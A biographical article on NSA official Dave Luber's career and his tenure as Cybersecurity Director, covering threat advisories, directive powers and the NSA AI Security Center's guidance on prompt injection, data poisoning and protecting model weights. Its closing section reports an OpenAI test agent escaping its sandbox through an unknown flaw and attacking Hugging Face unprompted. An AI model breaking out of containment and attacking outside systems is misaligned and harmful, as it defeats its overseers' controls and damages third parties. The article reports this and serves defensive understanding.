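# Dave Luber: his NSA career and his time as Cybersecurity Director, 2024–2025

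## Who is Dave Luber, and how did he rise at NSA and Cyber Command?

David P. (Dave) Luber is a retired American intelligence official. He spent his whole career, about 38 years, at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the US government's most sensitive systems. He ran its Cybersecurity Directorate from April 2024 until he retired at the end of May 2025. Earlier, he was the directorate's deputy director and the senior civilian at US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace.

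Luber joined NSA out of high school and stayed for decades. People with such careers usually leave little public record, but in his last few posts he gave keynotes and sat on panels, and the organizers published biographies of him. These biographies cover his titles and dates well but contain little about what he did, especially before 2015, and several reuse the same official text.

### NSA, Cyber Command and the Cybersecurity Directorate

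NSA has two missions, signals intelligence (SIGINT) and cybersecurity. SIGINT means gathering intelligence from foreign communications and electronic signals. In cybersecurity, the agency mainly protects national security systems, which are government systems that hold classified information or serve military and intelligence missions. In *Cybersecurity is National Security*, an episode of NSA's podcast, Luber said these include the systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and some systems in civilian departments. NSA also helps protect the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the US military.

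The two missions can conflict. Eavesdroppers want to hide what they have learned, because disclosing it may tip off the target, while defenders need to warn people. Luber usually answered that NSA can separate "what we know from how we know it" and share only the first part.

Cyber Command sits beside NSA at Fort Meade, Maryland, and one officer heads both. *U.S. Cyber Command elevates to combatant command* (Ferdinando, 2018) reports that in May 2018 the Pentagon made Cyber Command a combatant command, the top tier of US military commands, and Army general Paul Nakasone took charge. Luber said on the NSA podcast that NSA has the intelligence mission and Cyber Command has the military one, which covers defending the Defense Department's networks and giving cyber support to commanders around the world. The two work under different legal authorities, but some of their staff sit side by side.

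Nakasone also reorganized NSA's defensive side through a new Cybersecurity Directorate, which the agency announced in July 2019 and scheduled to start on 1 October. In *FAQ*, NSA's published explanation of the change, Pittore (2019) wrote that the directorate would unify the foreign intelligence and cyber defense missions and share information more readily with the people defending networks. Its first head was Anne Neuberger, who had led NSA's Russia Small Group, a team working on Russian threats. Luber gave much the same rationale for the directorate five years later in a podcast interview, Cyber Focus' *Signals Intelligence, Zero Trust, and the Next Generation Workforce* (2024). He said Nakasone wanted the intelligence and defensive expertise in one place so that what NSA learned about foreign hackers would shape its advice to defenders.

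### From work-study student to network operations

The trade reporter Miles Jamison (2025) dates Luber's arrival at NSA to 1987 in *Dave Luber to Retire as NSA Director of Cybersecurity*. George Barnes, a former deputy director of NSA, said in a statement to The Record for *NSA cyber director Luber to retire at month's end* that Luber started in a high-school work-study program. Luber said on the NSA podcast that he joined directly out of high school and earned his degrees at night. The two accounts are consistent if the program then resembled NSA's current *High School Work Study Program*, which offers students a paid part-time job for twenty hours a week during their senior year.

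Essentially the only source for the next two decades is an official biography that NIST, the federal standards agency, posted around the time he became deputy director of cybersecurity. It covers each decade in a sentence. He worked on automating NSA's business processes from 1987 to 1997, and on technical and operational collaboration, within NSA and with the other intelligence agencies, from 1997 to 2007. The biography doesn't name any system he built or office he ran in those years. A conference notice by McCormick (2019) has nearly identical phrases, which suggests that both drew on the same official text, so it adds no independent confirmation.

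Luber had worked at NSA for about fourteen years when he earned his first degree, a bachelor's in computer and information science, in 2001. He earned it at University of Maryland University College, now the University of Maryland Global Campus (UMGC), which caters to working adults. *Careers in Cyber Featuring David Luber '01* (2020), a UMGC alumni profile, gives the subject as "Computer Systems and Information Science." In 2004 he earned a master's in network security from Capitol College in Laurel, Maryland.

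In 2008, according to Jamison, he entered the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career federal managers. By then his work had moved to computer network operations, the military and intelligence term for breaking into, attacking and defending networks. According to NIST's biography, he developed new tactics for these operations sometime between 2007 and 2015.

At some stage Luber became chief of the Remote Operations Center, part of NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations. NSA's *National Security Agency Announces Dave Luber as Director of Cybersecurity* (2024) calls him "Chief of NSA's Remote Operations Center, Tailored Access Operations, and Computer Network Operations", which could easily be read as three separate commands, including the whole hacking unit. The Record corrected its own description of his role there on the day it reported his retirement, and the corrected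 article says he ran the center, under the larger unit. INSA's *Dave Luber*, a later biography from an intelligence trade association, also places the center "within" Tailored Access Operations. It adds that he was chief of Advanced Network Operations, which may or may not be the same job as the "Computer Network Operations" in NSA's list.

The distinction matters because the unit was very large. In *Inside the NSA's Ultra-Secret Hacking Group*, a 2013 article that drew on unnamed former officials, Matthew Aid wrote that it had more than 1,000 people and was the largest component of NSA's signals intelligence organization. It collected intelligence by secretly entering foreign computers and telephone systems and copying their data. Separate branches wrote the software, found ways into target systems and built the supporting infrastructure. Aid named Rob Joyce as the unit's head from April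 2013. Joyce later became Luber's boss in the Cybersecurity Directorate.

Much of the hacking took place at the Remote Operations Center. The Intercept's *The ROC* (2019) reproduces an internal NSA newsletter from September 2006, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. In it, the center's staff describe working around the clock to enter foreign networks remotely, extract data, locate terrorism suspects and run the covert infrastructure that supported this work. The newsletter predates the network operations work listed in Luber's official biography, so it shows what kind of place he ran but not what he decided there. No public account identifies an operation he directed.

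Luber said on Cyber Focus that defenders should use "the hacker mentality" when thinking about how to protect critical systems, and that people who have worked in both of NSA's missions are well placed to do it.

His biographies also list a Pentagon posting as a program director for the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. Jamison described the task only as improving operational support to military commanders and national agencies. No source gives exact dates, but the posting probably came at the end of this period, since the Office of the Secretary of Defense awarded him its Exceptional Civilian Service Medal in 2015, the year he left for Colorado.

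### Director of NSA Colorado, 2015–2018

Luber directed NSA Colorado, one of the agency's large centers outside Fort Meade, from 2015 to 2018. His official biography highlights his work on electronic intelligence (ELINT), which comes from signals that carry no speech or text, such as radar emissions. He was the agency's focal point for analyzing these signals and developing methods to do so. The biography also credits him with producing "integrated intelligence" for military use through partnerships, but again gives no example. Aid reported in 2013 that Tailored Access Operations, the agency's hacking group, also kept a small unit at the site, at NSA's listening post on Buckley Air Force Base, outside Denver.

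The publicly visible part of the job was outreach. In February 2018 NSA Colorado hosted University of Colorado Boulder students from Hacking 4 Defense, a 16-week project that the university and the site sponsored together. That May, NSA posted a photograph of Luber with the students and identified him as director. He also liked to tell audiences about a summer camp at a Denver language school, where about thirty 14-year-olds programmed in Python and worked with robots while speaking only Mandarin. He was still telling the story in 2024.

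### Executive director of Cyber Command, about 2018–2020

He next became executive director of Cyber Command. The executive director is the command's highest-ranking civilian and third in command, and is typically an NSA official on loan, according to DefenseScoop's *US Cyber Command is getting a new No. 3* (2024), which covered a later appointee.

Luber was probably at Cyber Command from roughly mid-2018 to mid-2020, though no announcement of his own appointment gives a firm start date. His time in Colorado ended in 2018, and McCormick's notice shows him in the new post by April 2019. UMGC still listed him there in July 2020. Luber said on Cyber Focus that he started in the Cybersecurity Directorate in 2020, and Jamison put his tenure at Cyber Command at two years.

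The official biographies describe the job in large numbers. Luber "led" an organization of over 12,000 personnel, they say, including six cyber components from the armed services and 133 Cyber Mission Force teams, the units that carry out the command's operations, with more than 6,000 people among them. He also shaped a budget of nearly $700 million. ("Shaped" is the official verb, and a modest one.)

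"Led" is imprecise, because Nakasone commanded Cyber Command throughout Luber's time there and held authority over the force. The biographies of David Frederick, who later held the same civilian post, are more exact. Billington CyberSecurity Summit's *David E. Frederick, Jr* gives the same figures of 12,000 people and $700 million, but says Frederick "assists the Commander in leading" them. NSA's *David E. Frederick, Jr* uses nearly the same wording and describes a portfolio of strategic management, including innovation and academic partnerships. U.S. Cyber Command's *Patrick Ware*, a profile of another successor, lists the job's duties as communication, talent management, partnerships, innovation and the development of new capabilities. The duties may have changed between holders, but they look like those of a senior manager. Luber's biographies also credit him with driving global operations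 to defend the Defense Department's network, but no outside account shows how far he did so in practice.

His public remarks at the time fit a management and partnership role. Trajectory Magazine's *Teamwork and a Talent Pipeline are Key to NSA's Future* (2019) covered his keynote at GEOINT 2019, a conference on intelligence from maps and imagery. "Let's face it, we are in an era of great power competition," he told the audience, naming Russia and China as well as Iran and North Korea. He accused foreign governments of stealing intellectual property and personal data and of using proxies to influence American elections. He said Cyber Command and NSA had worked with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to help protect the midterm elections.

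His most concrete proposal in that speech was for the intelligence agencies to agree on common standards for tagging data, including how secret each piece is, so that they could issue reports at the lowest classification possible. He pointed out that most troops in the field are not sitting at a top-secret terminal. This was an early form of the argument he later made about sharing intelligence with companies.

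He also promoted DreamPort, a facility in Columbia, Maryland, where Cyber Command brought in companies to work on new defensive tools. In a video for UMGC, he spoke about persistent engagement, the command's doctrine of continuously contesting hostile hackers instead of waiting for an attack. In November 2019 he spoke at CyCon U.S., a conference on cyber conflict whose theme that year was "Defending Forward", according to an Army photographer's caption (Siquig, 2019, *CyCon U.S. 2019*). That means disrupting attackers close to the source, before they reach American networks.

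### Deputy director of cybersecurity, 2020–2024

Luber returned to NSA in 2020 as deputy director of the Cybersecurity Directorate, which was then less than a year old. He served under Neuberger and then, from 2021, under Joyce. He had no documented part in founding the directorate. NSA credits Frederick with co-leading its design while Luber was still at Cyber Command.

Much of the work he described in public during these years went through the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which the directorate opened in about 2020 to share threat information with industry. The center is unclassified and stands outside NSA's gates, so company analysts can come in and talk. As deputy, he described it at a satellite security conference as a place for a two-way exchange about threats and vulnerabilities, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *NSA Leader Promotes Industry Collaboration on Cyber Issues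 Including Quantum Resistant Cryptography*.

He explained the method in more detail on a panel covered in C4ISRNET's *The cyber battlefield against China and Russia is constantly shifting*. The center was developing analytics to examine both NSA's foreign intelligence and industry analysts' findings. By comparing the results, NSA and industry could better understand an adversary's techniques and develop countermeasures together. NSA may know what a foreign hacking group is doing abroad, while a company sees what appears on its customers' machines.

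The best public example from his time as deputy is a May 2023 guide to finding Chinese state hackers in American critical infrastructure. The hackers, whom US officials call Volt Typhoon, used the operating system's ordinary commands instead of distinctive malware, a technique known as "living off the land". That makes them hard to spot, and Luber noted that they might return only every 90 days to check that they still had access. About a dozen companies contributed to the guide and agreed to let NSA name them in the acknowledgments, which he considered significant in itself.

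It is harder to establish how much Luber contributed to the center's growth. Jamison called him "instrumental" in its expansion, as did Core4ce, a defense contractor, when it announced that he was joining its board of advisors. Neither mentions a decision he made or a program he started, and their wording is so similar that both may have drawn on the same biography. Morgan Adamski directed the center for about four years, until 2024, and has a more direct claim to credit for its daily work. Luber was the second-ranking official in the directorate above it, so he plausibly deserves some of the credit. The Record, which had no stake in praising him, wrote more generally that he helped push NSA to share intelligence on digital threats and to work with industry and the operators of critical infrastructure. In September 2023, while he was still deputy, NSA set up its AI Security Center within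 the existing center.

NSA also worked on satellite security in these years. Luber said on the NSA podcast that it had worked for about three years with the Space Development Agency, which builds constellations of small military satellites in low orbit. NSA worked to ensure that strong encryption protected the ground stations, user equipment, radio links and spacecraft. Short schedules made this difficult. A small satellite can go from plan to orbit in about two years, he said on Cyber Focus, compared with ten for older programs, and nobody can add the security afterwards. By his count, the partnership had supported the launch of 27 satellites in one year.

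He also continued to promote recruiting. On the C4ISRNET panel, he said about 300 students took 12-week internships at NSA each summer, and 70% to 85% of them took full-time jobs there after graduating. Boise State University also quoted him on recruiting when he was deputy director. He called cybersecurity "a team sport", a phrase he used often.

NIST's biography of Luber lists the Knowlton Award (1999), two Meritorious Civilian Service Awards (2004 and 2008), a Presidential Meritorious Rank Award (2012), which goes to senior career executives, and the 2015 Pentagon medal. INSA's later list includes three of the presidential awards, medals from NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, and an award from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These official and association biographies don't include the citations that would explain what each honor was for.

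Joyce retired in early 2024 after 35 years at NSA, and Luber succeeded him on 1 April.

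## What did he do as NSA's Director of Cybersecurity?

### Taking over from Rob Joyce

NSA's *National Security Agency Announces Retirement of Cybersecurity Director* (2024), a press release of 20 February, named Luber as the successor to Joyce, who would leave on 31 March. The agency had just changed leaders itself. Kovacs, in *NSA Announces Retirement of Cybersecurity Director Rob Joyce*, pointed out that General Timothy Haugh had taken command of NSA and Cyber Command only a few weeks earlier. Luber became the directorate's third head, after Neuberger and Joyce. (IT Brew's *Threat actors in China becoming ‘more brazen,’ NSA says* (2024) gives his first day as 31 March, which was Joyce's last, but NSA's own announcement dates it to 1 April.)

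Joyce had been unusually visible for an NSA official. The Stack, a technology news site, described him as a public face of the agency's move toward openness, a regular at security conferences who was good with memes. Luber kept up the public appearances. On 8 May, five weeks into the job, he joined Joyce onstage for "State of the Hack", an annual session at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event in San Francisco. He appeared at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington in September and gave the Cyber Focus interview in October. Most of what outsiders know about his views as director comes from events like these.

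### What the post allowed him to do

Luber was also Deputy National Manager for National Security Systems. The director of NSA is the National Manager, so Haugh formally held the legal authority.

President Biden had strengthened the role two years earlier. The White House memorandum *Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense, and Intelligence Community* (NSM-8, 2022) let the National Manager give orders to other agencies about their national security systems. For this purpose, the term covered all Defense Department and intelligence agency systems, even those that would not otherwise count.

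The National Manager could respond to a substantial threat by issuing an emergency directive that told an agency to take any lawful action in running a system. For less urgent risks, the National Manager could issue a binding operational directive, which had the same force but required coordination with the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. Agencies also had to report known or suspected breaches to the National Manager, keep an inventory of their systems and use NSA-approved encryption. Joyce, quoted in NSA's *President Biden Signs Cybersecurity National Security Memorandum* (2022), expected the reporting to help NSA find weaknesses and detect attackers.

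The National Manager's authority was limited even inside government. Each agency remained responsible for protecting its own systems, and its head could exempt some of them from the rules, for example where compliance would reveal that a covert system belonged to the United States. The agency head had to explain the exemption to the National Manager. A National Manager who disagreed couldn't overrule the decision, and could only ask the agency head to take the dispute to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.

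The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for ordinary civilian government networks and issues its own directives for them. NSM-8 gave NSA no power over those networks or over companies' own networks. An NSA directive could apply to a company only if it ran a national security system for an agency. NSA could warn a water utility or a parts supplier, advise it and offer it services, but the company did not have to act. This helps explain why so much of Luber's public work was persuasion.

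In June 2026, after Luber had left, President Trump rescinded NSM-8 through the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026). The National Manager can still issue emergency directives, but the Committee on National Security Systems now issues other binding directives. The Deputy National Manager represents NSA on this interagency committee.

### From secret intelligence to public warning

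In his interviews, Luber described fairly consistently how the directorate turns intelligence into advice. First, NSA's foreign intelligence reveals something about what a hacking group is doing. Analysts then remove anything that would expose the source. Companies, other US agencies and foreign partners add what they can see. Each foreign partner "sees the Internet a little bit differently", he told Cyber Focus, so the combined picture is better than any one agency's.

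The last step is often a public advisory. Luber said on NSA's podcast that an advisory should direct system owners to the problems they need to fix first. NSA writes advisories mainly for national security systems, but other organizations can use them too. He thought it would be a major shortfall if only defense contractors benefited from what NSA learned.

Luber's usual example is the warnings about Volt Typhoon, although the two main ones came out while he was still deputy. The first, in May 2023, helped defenders look for the hackers, and the second, in February 2024, dealt more with the hackers' aims. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks, led the work on the second with NSA, the FBI and others. According to NSA's summary (2024), the hackers had already compromised communications, energy, transportation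 and water organizations, and had stayed inside some networks for years. The agencies judged that China was preparing to disrupt operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, in a major crisis or conflict with the United States, and that the hacking didn't look like ordinary espionage. They published a technical guide for defenders the same day as the second advisory.

Luber told Cyber Focus that defenders needed this help because Volt Typhoon's occasional check-ins were much less noticeable than the theft of industrial secrets. A thief has to move a lot of data, and the network's owner may notice the spike. Luber also pointed out that more countries were co-signing advisories. Japan, South Korea and Germany had joined several in 2024, alongside the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

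There is some evidence that the 2024 advisory reached the infrastructure owners it was meant for. In July 2025, after Luber had retired, Kristina Walter, the head of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, said that Volt Typhoon had "really failed" to stay hidden in American networks. According to The Record, she said that owners had contacted the government after the advisory to say they had found the hackers and wanted help. Brett Leatherman of the FBI said the publicity had forced the Chinese groups to abandon some methods and find new ones. Both officials were judging their own agencies' work, and Walter gave few details. Hackers who have changed their methods may also be harder to find.

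### China, Russia and ransomware

Luber took office concerned about Chinese hacking. He told IT Brew that it stood out for its "scope, scale, and sophistication", and that China's hackers had grown "more brazen". When a software flaw they are using becomes public, he said, they use it more widely instead of stopping. He was particularly worried about their access to the systems that control energy and water.

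At the RSA Conference, Luber said his greatest concern was "when cyber can turn to physical", according to HealthITSecurity's *NSA leadership discusses critical infrastructure cyber threats* (2024). He gave overflowing water as a small example and left the audience to imagine larger ones. He wouldn't discuss specific incidents, but he said transportation, energy and government organizations were all targets, according to ReversingLabs, a security company that wrote up the session.

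Luber advised organizations to keep records of network activity for longer and study them more closely. He repeated this advice at the Billington summit, where The Washington Times (2024) quoted him on the problem of spotting "a credentialed user doing nefarious activity". An intruder with a real employee's login may look normal on any given day, so defenders may need months of records to see that something is wrong. At the same event, Matthew Hartman of CISA called China's move from espionage to preparing for disruption the biggest change American defenders had yet seen. Luber was a little more restrained, calling it "very different from a tradecraft perspective".

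Luber thought Russia had shifted its focus in Ukraine from disruptive cyberattacks to spying. On Cyber Focus, he recalled that NSA had expected cyberattacks at the start of the full-scale war and had seen some, including one on the modems of the KA-SAT satellite network and others that erased data, but "we never saw the big bang". He said Russia had since concluded that spying on Ukrainian networks was more useful because the information could help it on the battlefield. He made the same point on 9 October 2024 at a Washington conference hosted by the security company Recorded Future, as The Washington Times and The Record both reported.

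This claim was about Ukraine and didn't mean that Russia had given up sabotage. A month earlier, NSA, the FBI, CISA and other agencies had accused a Russian military intelligence unit of carrying out espionage and sabotage against targets around the world since at least 2020. Luber's broader point was that governments choose the kind of hacking that suits their needs at the time.

He also took criminals seriously. He thought ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, had become a national security issue with the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which interrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast. At RSA, he said the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare had significantly harmed the economy and health services.

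### Security by design, zero trust and satellites

Luber supported "secure by design", CISA's campaign to get manufacturers to build security into their products from the start, but he didn't think it was enough. On the NSA podcast, he counted nine major vulnerabilities found since January in the products that guard the edge of a network. By the time of the Cyber Focus interview, he counted over a dozen, in devices from many manufacturers. He argued that an organization that relied only on its outer defenses didn't have a good plan.

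Luber advocated zero trust, which means designing a network on the assumption that someone will break in. The aim is to keep an intruder who compromises one machine from reaching important data. Organizations do this by checking users' identities, labeling sensitive data, dividing the network into small sections and keeping industrial controls apart from business systems. NSA published a series of guides to the Defense Department's version of the model, which covers users, devices, applications, data, networks, automation and monitoring.

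Luber applied the same thinking to satellites, telling Cyber Focus that a weakness in any part of a satellite system, on the ground or in orbit, could give an adversary an opening. Ground stations have much the same flaws as other business systems, he said, while large groups of satellites that pass data among themselves need new ways to manage encryption keys. He said the attack on KA-SAT had shown that owners should protect a satellite modem as carefully as a router or firewall. When the host, Frank Cilluffo, asked whether the government should designate space as critical infrastructure, Luber avoided the policy question. He replied that space was a critical warfighting domain and that his job was to help secure the national security systems in it. (A misplaced speaker label in the transcript makes it look as if Luber had been "very outspoken" on the subject, but the words are Cilluffo's.)

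He also listed quantum-resistant cryptography among NSA's priorities for the next five or ten years. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, and Luber wanted national security systems to be ready before Russia or China had one. NSA was working with NIST so that industry and the rest of government would have protection too.

### Recruiting before the job begins

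Luber talked about recruitment in nearly every long interview. He liked to say that NSA should work "left of launch" of a career, a military phrase for acting before a missile is launched. In practice this meant reaching people while they were still at school. GenCyber, which NSA runs with the National Science Foundation, funds cybersecurity programs for school students and teachers. In fiscal 2024 it funded 86 programs for about 2,000 people.

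Older students can attend National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity, which are colleges whose courses meet NSA standards. Luber said he had evaluated some of the first colleges to enter the program, and on the podcast he put the total at more than 470. He also promoted scholarships that pay part of a student's costs in return for government service. To recruit interns, he said they would hold a security clearance and do real work, and that NSA would keep using what they built.

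### The directorate's results in fiscal 2024

NSA's *Cybersecurity Year in Review* for fiscal 2024 is the fullest public account of the directorate's work around this time. In it, the agency is describing its own work, and Joyce was in charge for the first half of the fiscal year, which began in October 2023.

The review lists eight emergency directives and three binding operational directives. NSA also sent twelve notes about vulnerabilities that were urgent but not emergencies. These are the clearest evidence of the National Manager using his powers, though NSA didn't reveal what any directive ordered or how well agencies complied.

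The agency published 43 reports during the year, most of them with other US agencies or allies. The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center had grown from one industry partner to more than 1,300 in four years, and analysts had about 35,000 exchanges with partners in fiscal 2024. Enrollment in its security services for small defense contractors reached 1,000 companies. These services include blocking connections to known malicious sites and helping companies find weaknesses in their internet-facing systems.

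Most of these figures measure activity, so it's hard to tell from them how many intrusions the directorate prevented. Some are also inconsistent or unclear. The document's text gives 27 satellite launches, as Luber did on the podcast, but one of its graphics gives 30. NSA reported blocking over 3.4 million threats to a group of more than 20 military suppliers in Europe, but it didn't define a threat. If each was a single blocked connection, as seems likely, the total shows little about serious attacks.

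In one case, NSA found that hackers were trying to exploit known flaws in software used by several transport contractors for the US military. It alerted the companies, which fixed the flaws within hours and confirmed that nobody had broken in.

In the review's opening letter, Luber called partnerships "a powerful deterrent". The transport contractors' case supports the more modest claim that sharing information can help companies fix a vulnerability in time. Nothing in the review shows that a foreign government held back because of NSA's partnerships.

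## What was his part in the AI Security Center, and what has he said about AI?

Luber inherited the AI Security Center when he became director. He oversaw it from a distance, as it was part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and its own chief ran it day to day. He explained its work in public and gave the official statement when it released its first guidance. Public accounts of the center contain no example of a decision he made about its research or staff.

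### How the center began

General Nakasone announced the center at the National Press Club on 28 September 2023, near the end of his time as NSA's director. The Associated Press's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) links the announcement to an NSA study that identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem. Nakasone said the United States was ahead in AI but that its lead "should not be taken for granted", and he stressed the threat from China.

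According to the Department of Defense's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, Nakasone was consolidating work already under way across NSA. He wanted one office to use foreign intelligence to develop best practices, methods for evaluating AI systems and frameworks for judging their risks. The office would serve national security systems and the defense industrial base, already the directorate's main customers.

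Tahira Mammen, the AI Security Center's acting chief in 2024, told Federal News Network how the center was supposed to work. NSA's intelligence side learns what foreign governments want to do to American AI systems. The companies that build the systems add what they know. The center combines the two into a picture of the threat and passes it to NSA's researchers, who look for ways to detect and counter it. She said there weren't many AI security experts in the world, so it made sense to put NSA's in one place.

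Mammen also called the center a joint venture between NSA's research arm and its cybersecurity mission, and Luber ran only the cybersecurity mission. The center sat in his directorate but depended partly on experts from elsewhere in the agency, which is another reason not to treat its work as his own.

### What the center protects against

NSA says on its web page for the center that the center's goal is to defend the nation's AI, and that adversaries are already using and testing tools to attack it. Such attacks can make an AI system learn, do or reveal the wrong thing.

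Suppose an agency trains a program to spot malicious email. An attacker who can slip mislabeled messages into the training data could make the program learn the wrong thing, such as that a certain kind of attack is harmless. Specialists call this data poisoning. An AI assistant does the wrong thing if it follows instructions hidden in a web page, for example by sending a stranger its user's private file. This is prompt injection. A model trained on confidential records reveals the wrong thing if an outsider can get it to repeat them by asking certain questions.

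All three examples involve an attacker, but an AI system can also go wrong without one. Work on alignment, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers and users intend, is largely about failures that involve no attacker. The center focused first on attackers. Mammen said it wanted to understand what a model was doing "not just in the safety aspect, but really with a focus on security", and the dangers she named were deliberate poisoning of models and data.

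### The first guidance

The center published its first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), on 15 April, two weeks after Luber became director. CISA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity centers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain joined NSA in issuing it. Seven agencies in five countries had to agree on the text, so they had probably finished most of the work while Joyce was still in charge and Luber was deputy.

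In its press release, NSA (2024) said the guidance was for owners of national security systems and for defense companies that planned to run AI systems built by someone else. The agencies wrote it for organizations that host such a system on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the stakes are high. They excluded organizations that only use an AI service hosted by another company, such as an office whose staff use a commercial chatbot over the internet.

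Mammen said the center began with deployment because system owners needed immediate help with it. They wanted the latest AI, and most of it came from private companies.

Much of the advice concerns the computers and networks around the model. The agencies recommend that whoever is accountable for an organization's cybersecurity also be accountable for the security of its AI. The buyer should require the developer to supply a threat model (an analysis of how someone might attack the system) and should use it to find gaps in its own defenses. The model should run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. Firewalls should admit only approved connections, and defenders should be able to cut off all incoming connections in a major incident. The agencies also recommend the zero trust approach that Luber promoted elsewhere.

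The agencies warn organizations not to run a newly acquired model on their main network until staff have inspected it in a secure area and scanned it for malicious code. Digital signatures and checksums can confirm that a file came from the developer and that nobody has altered it. After any change to the model, the organization should test it again, including by attacking it, and be ready to return quickly to the last version that worked. It should also filter what users and other programs send to the model, to guard against prompt injection, and keep logs of what goes in and comes out.

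The most distinctive advice is about model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, data and expertise, and a thief who copies the weights gets the result without doing the training. The agencies therefore want organizations to encrypt the weights and keep the keys in a separate tamper-resistant device. They recommend storing the weights in an isolated part of the network and requiring two people to act together before anyone can reach them. They also advise switching off unneeded communications hardware and guarding against side channels, which are physical traces, such as electromagnetic signals, that can reveal what a computer is processing.

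The agencies say outside experts should try to break into the system before launch. Once it is running, administrators should log in from dedicated, secured workstations. Staff should watch for large numbers of repetitive queries, which may mean that someone is using a program to probe the model for weaknesses. An updated model should pass a full evaluation before it replaces the old one. The agencies also want backups, particularly of logs, that nobody can alter, so that an intruder can't erase the evidence.

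Most of this would have been familiar to any network defender in 2024. Mammen acknowledged this, describing the document as a first checklist that added measures for AI, such as protecting weights, to NSA's existing advice on zero trust and access control. That was a sensible place to start, because an attacker who can steal an administrator's password doesn't need a clever trick against the model. But the list is long, and the agencies give little help with priorities. Of the eight measures they call "particularly important" at the end, some, such as keeping aware of new threats, are very general.

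The guidance, which NSA released as an information sheet, was also only advice that organizations could adapt to their circumstances or ignore.

### The guidance that followed

In the same press release, NSA promised further publications on data security, content authenticity, model security, identity management, testing and red teaming (having friendly experts attack a system), incident response, and recovery.

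NSA covered two of these topics before Luber retired. In January 2025 it published guidance with allied agencies on content credentials, which are records attached to an image, video or other file that show its origin and edits. They address content authenticity, which became harder to establish once AI could produce convincing fakes. In May 2025, in Luber's last weeks as director, the center and its partners published guidance on the data used to train and run AI systems. It covers data from untrustworthy suppliers, deliberate poisoning, and drift, which is when the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data.

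Mammen had told Federal News Network in 2024 that data was a high priority and probably next, and the center's data guidance came about a year after its first. NSA did not publish the guidance that best fits incident response until October 2026, well over a year after Luber left.

### What Luber said as director

In a brief statement in the April 2024 press release, Luber said, "AI brings unprecedented opportunity, but also can present opportunities for malicious activity." He added that NSA was well placed to help because it combined cybersecurity guidance, AI expertise and threat analysis. This is standard press-release language, and NSA used nearly the same phrase about unprecedented opportunity on the center's web page.

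Luber said more on NSA's podcast, in an episode released in September 2024. He probably recorded it that spring, because he said the center was six months old and spoke of the April guidance as recent. His co-guest, Major General Jerry Carter, the directorate's deputy director for combat support, brought up AI. Carter was interested in how it could help commanders make better decisions on the battlefield, and he wanted the armed services to adopt it, but safely.

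Luber replied that the center had three objectives. The first was to detect and counter foreign threats to the AI that the government wanted to use in national security systems. The second was to build close partnerships with industry and with the military and intelligence organizations that would use the technology. The third was to develop and promote good practice in securing AI. He pointed listeners to the April guidance and said more would follow.

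In both statements, Luber treated AI as a valuable new kind of government system that needed protection from foreign hackers. General Haugh, his superior, expressed a similar view at the Billington summit that September. Haugh said NSA could help most with AI security, by protecting the intellectual property in AI and defending models so that they were "being used properly". He also said NSA was helping the government understand the risk of AI in adversaries' hands, which Luber did not mention in his podcast answer.

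### What he said after retiring

By August 2026 Luber was talking about AI as a weapon for hackers. He appeared with Joyce, his predecessor, on a panel at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. A few weeks earlier, an AI agent in an OpenAI test had broken into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards deliberately reduced. The agent got out of its isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had told it to.

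Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026) covers the panel. Joyce made the comparison in the headline, to a program that disrupted thousands of computers in 1988. He also admitted that he had been wrong to expect language models to help mainly with phishing emails and fake media. He commented on the speed of attacks and argued that companies should install security updates on internet-facing devices immediately, without testing them first. Jamison (2026), in *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations*, presented the panel as a joint warning, which makes it easy to attribute Joyce's remarks to Luber as well.

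Luber said that five years earlier, zero-days had mostly belonged to well-funded government hackers, while ransomware gangs relied on known flaws that their victims had failed to patch. A zero-day is a software flaw that the developer doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. "I think that's changed," he said. As advanced AI spread, he said, the gangs could acquire more zero-days and use them more freely.

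The reasoning is plausible. Zero-days were scarce because finding one took rare skill and a lot of time. A government had reason to save one for an important target, since each use risked exposing it. If AI makes new ones easy to find, a criminal group has less reason to save them. Prompt patching, the usual advice for keeping ransomware out, doesn't protect against a flaw that has no patch.

The Hugging Face incident supports the first half of this argument because it shows that AI could already find and use a zero-day without a person guiding each step. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), the agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in one of OpenAI's internal services, then exploited two more flaws at Hugging Face. But the agent ran partly on an unreleased research prototype, which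 a ransomware gang would not have had. The incident doesn't show that criminals were using AI-discovered zero-days by then, and Nextgov quoted no example of this from Luber.

*Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Microsoft had linked an AI tool called CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider, in which the intruder reached subscriber records and planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes.

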